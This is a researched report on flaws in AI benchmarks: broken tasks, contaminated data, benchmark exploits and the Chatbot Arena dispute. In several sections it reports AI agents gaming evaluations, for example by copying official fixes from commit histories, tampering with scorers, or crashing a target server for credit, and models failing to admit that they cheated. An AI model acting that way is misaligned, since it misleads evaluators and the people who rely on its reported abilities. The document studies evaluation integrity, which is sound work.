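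The first public objection to OpenAI's endorsement came a day later, in a post on the forum LessWrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address, so they can't show whether the new feature works. In a task from the software flipt, the original programmers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later corrected this, but Pro uses the tests from before the correction, so a model that gets the logic right fails. A commenter who had audited the entire set judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, and had raised the problem in the benchmark's repository without getting a reply.

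In May, Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, measured Pro's grading errors. It ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random Pro tasks and had a language model judge whether each solution worked, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. By that judge's verdicts, Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that correctly solved 60% of the tasks would score about 49% (0.60 × 0.76 + 0.40 × 0.085), and a perfect model would score 76%.

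OpenAI retracted its recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, top scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and searched the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined and judged each task before they saw the filter's analysis. They classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

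The reviewers found overly strict tests and missing requirements, as in Verified, along with misleading descriptions and tests too weak to catch incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, so some of the broken tasks must be passable. The table gives the smallest number of broken tasks that a model with this score must have passed, assuming it passed every sound task.

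| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Highest score if no broken task can be passed | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Fewest broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is weak tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Fewest passes that weak tests cannot explain | about 26 | about 36 |

Weak tests, which let a model pass with unfinished work, are the easiest explanation but not a complete one. A model that passed every task with weak tests would still have needed to pass a few dozen whose main fault was a strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading description. It could do so by guessing the missing detail from nearby code, remembering the original fix or looking it up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro in June because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit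 histories, the records of past changes to the code. Neither passing nor failing a task that OpenAI calls broken is therefore good evidence of skill.

The puzzle does not arise on the leaderboard that Scale Labs runs itself, where the best model scores 61.5%, below every ceiling in the table. Scale's page lists GPT-5 at 23.3% in its first results and at 41.8%, with a high reasoning setting, on the later leaderboard, so some of the eight-month rise probably came from changes in how testers ran the models.

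### Selection, disagreement and self-interest

OpenAI's choice of tasks to review determined which faults it could find. In Verified, it looked for impossible tasks among those that o3 failed, which was efficient because a task that o3 solves regularly can't be impossible. But models tend to pass lenient tasks, so this search would have missed most of them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found insufficient tests in 5.2% of Verified's tasks. For Pro, OpenAI's filter considered more than failures, but OpenAI reports no human review of the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. The LessWrong audit used a random sample and found that leniency was the most common fault, whereas OpenAI's engineers named it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The true share of broken tasks in Pro could therefore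 be higher than 30%.

The share of broken tasks could also be lower, depending on how unfair a task must be to count as broken. OpenAI's engineers were stricter than its agents, and the two reviews overlapped on the type of fault in 74% of cases. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent read all 731 public tasks and found major faults in 85 of them (11.6%) and only minor faults in another 142 (19.4%). They class a fault as minor if a competent developer could work out what the tests want, though not immediately. Together, these make up 31% of the tasks, close to OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI and Wang and colleagues may not have flagged the same tasks, but much of their disagreement could be about how serious a fault must be for a task to count as broken.

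OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, and it released its audit of Pro in the same week as its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can choose which benchmarks to audit and when, and has little reason to look for faults in one that makes its models look good. The individual findings are harder to dismiss because anyone can check them, for example by seeing whether a description mentions get_annotation. The retraction was also awkward for OpenAI, which had recommended Pro less than five months earlier. Several auditors with different interests, including a competitor of Scale, had already found substantial faults.

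| Audit of Pro | Tasks examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | Entire set | 15–24% unsolvable |
| Datacurve | 30 at random | 24% of correct solutions rejected, 8.5% of wrong ones accepted |
| Wang and colleagues | All 731 public tasks | 11.6% with major faults, 19.4% with only minor ones |
| OpenAI, agent-assisted | 286 flagged by a filter | 27.4% of the benchmark broken |
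| OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 | 34.1% of the benchmark broken |

### Humanity's Last Exam

Anyone with the software can rerun a coding test, but checking a biology answer key requires weighing published evidence, which specialists may do differently. This difficulty arose in a 2025 dispute over Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents the question set as the final broad academic benchmark of its kind, needed because models scored over 90% on older tests.

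*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to check 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from the exam. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse's own figure for contradicted answers was 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points, as quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*.

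One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, but FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever existed, that it is probably a solid, and that papers on the abundance of noble gases don't count it as terrestrial matter. Another question is how long a single-dose ampule remains usable once punctured in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmaceutical standard as applying that limit to vials and concluded that the contents of an ampule should be used immediately.

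FutureHouse attributed the errors to how the makers selected questions. Writers had to show that leading models got a question wrong, and reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. As with ImageNet-Hard, this filter favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key and that models answer 80% of the other 95 correctly. The filter keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to 21%.

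The makers responded with their own review and a revised paper. They found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers to a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They added that the figure would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's. The counting rule may therefore explain most of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%, although the two sets of questions were not identical.

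The remaining disagreement is about what the percentage means. The makers regard 18% as normal for difficult expert material and point out that physicians often disagree on complex cases. But their instructions to reviewers asked for questions with an "objectively correct, univocal answer". By that standard, a question that divides specialists is a poor one even if the official answer is right. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks, which gave users an alternative but did not settle the disagreement.

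### EVMbench

EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released on February 18, 2026, tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Its answer key lists 120 vulnerabilities from 40 earlier security reviews. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that reviews smart contracts, checked part of the list and announced on March 2 that at least four of the flaws, all rated high severity, could not be exploited. Disputes over security flaws should be easier to settle than disputes over other test answers, because people can test whether an attack works.

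One of the four supposed flaws would let an attacker drain a pool of funds by calling its withdrawal function again before the first call finishes. OpenZeppelin's engineers replied that every nested call still subtracts from the attacker's balance, and the programming language cancels the whole transaction if the balance goes below zero. Another depends on numbers wrapping around when a subtraction goes below zero, which the contract's version of the language does not allow. The remaining two involve reusing a signature on a different network and collecting a refund twice, and OpenZeppelin identified a defence in the code against each.

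If OpenZeppelin is right, agents gain credit for reporting these flaws and lose it for correctly ignoring them. Four items out of 120 make up 3.3 percentage points of the score, so four such errors could reorder a leaderboard, as the company claimed, only where competitors are close. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) later reported that the firm's tool had found 67% of the listed flaws, against 47% for a Claude Opus model. Even if the tool's score included all four disputed flaws and the Claude model's included none, removing them would leave a gap of about 17 points.

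The four errors do not establish an error rate for the benchmark, because OpenZeppelin reviewed only a subset and did not report how many flaws it checked. It chose security reviews from after August 2025 so that models were less likely to have seen them in training. OpenZeppelin also had a commercial interest, since it was developing AI security products. Its argument is still easy to test, because anyone defending the answer key could run the four attacks.

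EVMbench also faced an objection that correcting its answer key would not resolve. Researchers at the security firm BlockSec tested AI agents on more recent incidents and found that the benchmark may have overstated AI's ability to work without human reviewers, according to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'*.

### Automated audits

Having six engineers check each task is expensive, so Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 instead, at a cost of roughly $0.60 per task. One agent gathers each task's instructions, files, tests and reference answer. A second agent reads them and considers a hypothetical group of five experienced developers who are given only the instructions. If most of them could not reliably produce a solution that the tests accept, the task counts as faulty. The second agent then rates the fault as major or minor, cites the files that support its finding and proposes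 a correction.

In May 2026 the researchers applied this method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in a further 15.1%. Mathematics had the lowest rate of major faults, at 13.2%, followed by coding at 14.1%. Safety and alignment had the highest, at 42.2%, often because of complicated marking schemes or unreliable AI graders. Rates in that category varied from 12 of 150 tasks in DeceptionBench to 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench. When an audit flags nearly every task, it may be wrong about the benchmark's format.

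Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings, from 12 widely used benchmarks, and agreed fully with 73% of them and at least partly with 91%. If the 73% rate held for the whole collection, the rate of major faults would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. But the auditor also misses faults. It found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently corrected.

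The result also depends on what the auditor is given. In the main study it read only the task materials. It reported more major faults on eight benchmarks when the researchers also gave it records of agents attempting the tasks. Without the records, it had flagged on average only 53% of these faults as major. In the smaller study the auditor was especially accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25 major findings. From the task materials alone, it had found major faults in 21 of Verified's 500 tasks, about a quarter of OpenAI's 82, but it flagged both the pylint and the sympy tasks without looking up OpenAI's article.

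Wang and colleagues then recalculated the public leaderboards without the flagged tasks. When they removed every task with a major or minor fault from Verified, the top score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%. The top three systems kept their places, but one lower down rose eight places and another fell eight. Only half a percentage point separated seventh place from fifteenth after the change, so a small difference in score could move a system several places. When they removed only the tasks with major faults, scores rose by about five points and most systems moved no more than two places.

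The smaller correction is safer because a competent programmer can, by definition, overcome a minor fault, so removing tasks with minor faults also removes some legitimate difficulty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an AI developer could inflate its score by selectively excluding flagged tasks, and they published the evidence for every finding so that others can contest their findings.

Correcting flawed questions sometimes changes model rankings more than it did on Verified. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a method that uses statistics to find questions on which unusually many models fail, then uses a language model to explain which ones deserve human review. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged had demonstrable flaws. One grader had accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest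 to second place after corrections. Like OpenAI's audit of Verified, the method starts from failures, so it is poorly suited to finding questions that are too easy to pass. Sanmi Koyejo, who led the work, called benchmark makers' reaction "mixed", saying that most accepted the need for more reliable measurement but were often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

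## Controlled demonstrations that a score can mislead

Reading a task can show that it is faulty, but not why a particular model passed it. To find out, researchers change one part of a test, such as the wording of a question or the software around the model, and measure how the score changes. These experiments can prove that a false pass is possible, but finding out how many published scores were inflated usually requires records of real test runs, which are scarcer.

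### What models could recite from SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's evidence that SWE-bench Verified was contaminated came from an automated test in which GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the identifier, description, original fix and tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out details of the task. GPT-5 could adapt its prompts to earlier replies and write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model graded each reply for contamination, from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 might have revealed the answers itself, a second judge checked the strong cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

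Those examples vary in strength. GPT-5.2 received the identifier of a task from the web framework Django and part of a sentence from the task's description. It reproduced the fix, including a check for a missing password that the excerpt did not mention. Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier and produced details from the task's description, the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. But the fix had deleted those lines, so any model taking the test would find them in the code it was given. This example is therefore better evidence that the model was familiar with Astropy than that it knew the answer.

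OpenAI reported evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, but it did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite or how large the advantage was. Without those figures, we can't calculate how many points recitation added to a model's score. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, cites earlier research that distinguishes memorization, where the model has stored an item, from exploitation, where the stored item changes its answer. A model can memorize a task without exploiting it. It may also have been able to solve the task anyway, which is quite likely for a two-line fix.

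Models also know popular software well enough to guess many file paths. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for files outside the benchmark. The 23-point gap is a better indication of exposure to the benchmark than the 76% figure.

GPT-5.2's passes on 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible are closer to evidence of exploitation. In one, the hidden tests require a setting called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django introduced this setting around version 4.1 and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Outside knowledge probably changed this result, although it came from Django's release notes and not necessarily from the benchmark. If all 31 passes depended on such knowledge, they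 would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score. Memory may have helped with sound tasks too, but that can't be determined from the passes alone.

### How many points exposure adds

Researchers can measure how much contamination raises a score by training a model on the test. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One version, trained on 15,000 clean examples, averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, contamination raised the score from 22% to 40%, but the model still failed most of the questions even though it had been trained on three copies of them. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2% across the six benchmarks.

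How much a leak inflates scores depends on how much the model trains on the leaked questions. In the models that Xiao and Cheng used to calibrate their check, a single pass through the questions raised scores on the original wording by about 6 points, compared with 19 in the standard version of the leak. Both experiments used small models and concentrated exposure to the leaked questions. In a commercial model's training data, a test question may appear only once or twice among a vast amount of other text, or many times if people discuss the benchmark online.

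The best available estimate of contamination in real leaderboard entries comes from *BenchChecker*, by Wu, He and colleagues (2026). They give a model the beginnings of distinctive code fragments from a project and count how often it completes them exactly, which indicates whether the project was in its training data. They then check whether the fix for each task was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. If so, the model has probably seen it. On three open models with known training data, the method separated contaminated from clean tasks with an AUC of about 0.9 (1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

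The ten best SWE-bench Verified entries as of October 2025 scored 5% to 12% lower, in relative terms, on the tasks judged clean. But the clean tasks are also harder, since tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours make up 14% of them, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. The last column of the table corrects for this by weighting each difficulty level by its share of the full benchmark.

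| Entry | All 500 tasks | 174 clean tasks | Clean tasks, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed (smallest drop) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet (largest drop) | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |

The adjustment reduces the drops from about 4 and 8 points to about 1 and 5. With only 174 clean tasks, the standard error is more than 3 points, so the smaller drop could easily be chance. The clean tasks may differ in other ways, because they are the ones whose fixes programmers later removed or rewrote.

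Wu and colleagues also found that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for one from 2025, and concluded that the benchmark still reflected real progress. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. Wu and colleagues' data end before OpenAI's probe, so the newest models could be different, but OpenAI published no measurement showing that they are.

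### High scores from agents that did no work

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether an agent could score well on eight benchmarks without solving any tasks. The agent scored 100% on six, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld (a test of computer use), according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

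*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) applies the method to ten benchmarks. Its system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark computes its scores, search for eight known classes of flaw, and build a working exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during the test. BenchJack found 219 flaws and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The table gives the main class of flaw in six of the benchmarks.

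| Benchmark | Skill tested | Main class of flaw | Score without solving a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | Scorer trusts output that the agent can alter | Over 90% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Larger code changes | The same, and agent and scorer share an environment | Over 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | Agent and scorer share an environment | Over 90% |
| WebArena | Using websites | Answers within the agent's reach; loose text matching | Over 90% |
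| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | Scorer trusts output that the agent can alter | Over 90% (73% in April) |
| AgentBench | Mixed | Scorer runs material supplied by the agent | Under 90% |

The Berkeley researchers told their agent to look for weaknesses and let it study the scoring code in advance, while a model in an ordinary evaluation is trying to do the task and usually can't see that code. Their April results therefore don't show that benchmark scores measure nothing, as the blog post *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks* (hrbrmstr, 2026) concluded. The Berkeley paper also argues that the problem is already widespread, partly by citing OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified as having found tests that could pass incorrect solutions. The faults OpenAI reported were mainly tests that rejected correct solutions, which weakens that part of the paper's case.

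In a more realistic test, Saxena, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) gave leading models only the task description and found that the models could trick the scoring in 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks, or 16%. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made the tasks impossible, so that every pass had to be false. Some leading models cheated on a majority of these tasks. Models may cheat more when they have no honest way to succeed, so that rate can't be applied to a normal leaderboard.

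### Copying from commit histories

One of these weaknesses has affected real scores. A coding benchmark gives the agent a copy of a project, which may include the commit history. Unless someone has removed the later commits, that history contains the official fix. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that SWE-Bench Pro had this fault and that Datacurve, the maker of DeepSWE, had caught Claude models passing tasks by reading the stored fix. Datacurve flagged more than 12% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

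Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index because of such copying. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. The change can't be used to measure any unfair advantage its rivals had from copying, because DeepSWE has different tasks as well as a different defence against copying.

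IQuest-Coder-V1, an open model that beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench, allows a cleaner comparison. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the model's test environment contained the complete code history, including future changes. The model looked up this history in about a quarter of its runs, yet its score fell only from 81.4% to 76.2% after the discovery. If those figures are right, the model could solve most of the copied tasks without the history, so the share of runs with cheating can be several times larger than the number of points gained.

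The Center for AI Safety dealt with the problem in its own copy of SWE-Bench Pro by blocking access to GitHub and hiding the original history until the agent had finished. It warned that other copies might remain unpatched and that its own fixes might be incomplete. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, an AI developer's account of its own agent, reports that removing the history exposed further shortcuts, some of which no change to the benchmark could prevent.

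### How often cheating affects real results

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used an AI tool to search its past evaluation records for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported that cheating had produced a successful result in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known security flaws. On CVE-Bench, several models crashed the target server by overloading it, and the scorer credited them with exploiting the intended flaw.

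These are minimum figures, since the tool may have missed cases. Averages can also hide differences between models. CAISI found five SWE-bench Verified passes in which a model had satisfied the tests without a genuine fix, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. These passes raised o4-mini's score by about one point and did not affect other models' scores. Failed attempts to pass this way were much more common than successful ones.

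Later models often try to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with explicit rules, and all five broke the rules in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff read the records of all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of their knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated the results. A model that often cheats can still get an accurate score if the evaluator catches it. AISI also found that asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking, because models often failed to acknowledge what they had done.

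Detecting cheating is sometimes not enough to produce a reliable score. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to R&D World, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule. It was 71 hours when they were left out, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. In such cases, people dispute what the score should mean because a model that cheated on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly.

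Developers can cheat too. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* lists entries that the benchmark's team removed or rescored. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent and later apologized. Another had uploaded the test files with its agent and said this was an accident. These cases show that false passes reached a public leaderboard, but the list includes only the entries the team caught, so it can't be used to calculate the rate among all entries.

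### The same model in a different set-up

Scores can also differ when nobody cheats. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the choices an evaluator makes that can affect a score, starting with the prompt. Four popular software packages each run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with different instructions or settings. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness of the answers for gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI found that these differences were not statistically significant, though some coverage attributed them to the configuration. With 198 questions, a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points.

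Agent software has a much clearer effect. On SWE-bench Verified, changing this software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. *Benchmarks as Software*, a study of Terminal-Bench, found that the same OpenAI model scored up to 29.9 points lower when researchers replaced the agent program Codex with Terminus 2. Allowing more time per task closed the gap, so the lower score reflected the time limit more than any lack of ability.

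An open model's score also depends on which company runs it. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same models through different providers, and GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with the best providers and below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder. Some providers refused requests or cut answers short. Epoch AI retried up to three times and then marked the answer wrong, which it does not normally do for its published scores, so the widest gaps reflect the provider's reliability more than the model's ability. The developer MiniMax also reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

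Two honest parties can therefore publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. If a developer runs the model in its own coding product and a laboratory runs it in the same simple scaffold it uses for every model, they are measuring different systems, and both scores can be correct. Epoch AI recommends the common scaffold for comparing models and the leading products for finding out what the best systems can do. Disputes begin when someone cites one score to refute the other without stating the set-up.

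These experiments show how far a developer could raise a score by choosing a favourable set-up, but not how many developers do so. Some evidence on this comes from Epoch AI, which compared GPQA-Diamond scores for eight developers' models with its own runs. Seven of the scores came from the developers, and the eighth, for Mistral Large, came from an outside evaluator whose results the company endorsed. None differed significantly from Epoch AI's result. Six were higher and two lower, with an average difference of 0.7 points.

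That is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark, but not against small ones, because a developer's score had to differ by roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. GPQA-Diamond also requires no agent software, so it gives developers much less freedom than a coding benchmark, where the choice of scaffold alone can change a score by 15 points.

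## Re-analysis of leaderboard data: the Chatbot Arena dispute

On a leaderboard based on public votes, visitors write the questions and judge the answers, so developers can't choose the prompts or the scaffold, but they do choose which models to enter. In April 2025, researchers accused Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard of this kind, of letting a few large companies enter many models privately and publish only the best result.

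### From votes to a score

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena, and then Arena in January 2026. The platform picks two models to answer a visitor's prompt and labels them "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the models' names appear only after the vote, so nobody can vote based on reputation.

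A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model a strength ξ such that

P(A beats B) = exp(ξ_A) / (exp(ξ_A) + exp(ξ_B))

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and the Arena converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings. On that scale, with scores R, the formula becomes

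P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In August 2026, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, Claude Fable 5 led the text leaderboard with 1508 points, and OpenAI's best model was 18th with 1482. With a 26-point gap, voters would prefer the leader about 54% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−26/400)) ≈ 0.54). Only ten points separated first place from fourth, so an error too small for most users to notice could change which company leads.

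The formula assumes that one number per model can predict every matchup, which is not quite true. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million votes and found that those between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the main dispute is about which models enter and what data their makers receive.

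### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, quickly took second place on the Arena, The Verge reported in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that testers then noticed the Arena version was not the one Meta had released to the public. Meta said it had been experimenting.

The Arena responded on April 8 with a statement that Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced on his blog. The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to optimize for human preference, and that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They published more than 2,000 of the model's matchups, began testing the public version and promised to update their policies. Meta's launch announcement,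 which Willison also quoted, had partly disclosed the difference by attributing the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version".

*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the public version was in 32nd place by April 12 and that the score differences between models were often marginal. The votes may have accurately measured how much people liked the model Meta entered, but the mistake was to treat its score as evidence about a different model. Meta and the Arena both accepted that the versions differed, so evidence settled this part of the dispute within days.

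### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a much broader critique, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, at the end of April. They combined records of about 2 million matchups, or "battles", covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The Arena's public data left out private models, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 battles from the website between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it.

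"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private models to Meta, all tested in the month before the Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. It found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks, and none from academic labs. The counts are approximate because they rely on the models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. However, the Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta with pre-release testing, and its published list of the paper's errors did not include the figure of 27.

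Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for the AI company Cohere or its research division, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. BetaKit reported that Cohere's Command A model ranked 19th at the time. Singh and colleagues disclose this connection and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. Cohere had an interest in the outcome, but its position also gave the researchers sources of evidence that most outsiders lacked, including the prompts the Arena had sent to its models and the chance to enter test models of their own.

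*The Leaderboard Illusion* described private testing of many model variants as an "unstated policy" that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the platform had room for. It said that larger companies submitted more models because they developed more, and that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

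Each side is partly right. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the Arena, did publish a policy letting companies test unreleased models anonymously, but it described the steps for a single model. In its reply, LMArena promised to "explicitly state" that every company could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear. Companies that knew about the rule would have had an advantage over those that did not, even if it applied to everyone.

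### A better model or a lucky score?

The Arena first argued that it published a score only for the model a company released, so the company could not simply report the highest score from testing. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a company could still test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the others unpublished.

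How much this helps depends on why the scores differ. Suppose a company tests N variants. Each variant's measured score is its true strength plus an error that arises because it has received a limited number of votes. If the true strengths have a standard deviation of τ and the errors a standard deviation of σ, and both follow a bell curve, the best measured score should exceed the average by

gain = c_N × √(τ² + σ²)

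Here c_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.5 for 10 variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. On average, τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the gain is real and the rest is luck.

The scoring formula gives an estimate of how much luck can raise the best variant's score. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points, ignoring ties and any uncertainty in the opponents' scores. With 3,000 votes per variant, that is about 6 points, so luck alone would put the best of 50 identical variants about 14 points above their average. LMArena reported a similar figure from its own simulation, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena's estimate is therefore believable, but it isn't an upper limit. With only 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points above their average.

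Singh and colleagues first published a simulation showing a gain of about 100 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena's team objected that the researchers had drawn the scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread and had mixed real differences between variants with random error. The researchers now simulate battles and fit the Bradley-Terry model to them. They report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although one summary in the paper still gives about 100 points for 10.

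The figures of 50 and 11 points estimate different effects. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a total spread of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, random error would account for only about 5% of that gain, and the rest would come from real differences between the variants. The Arena's 11 points come entirely from random error, because its simulation used identical variants.

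Singh and colleagues also tested the live Arena by entering the same small Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. The 17-point difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so chance easily explains it. But the critics argue that companies can exploit chance differences, and a company that could discard the lower score would have gained four places without improving its model. In another test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real, although the researchers chose these scores to show the extremes.

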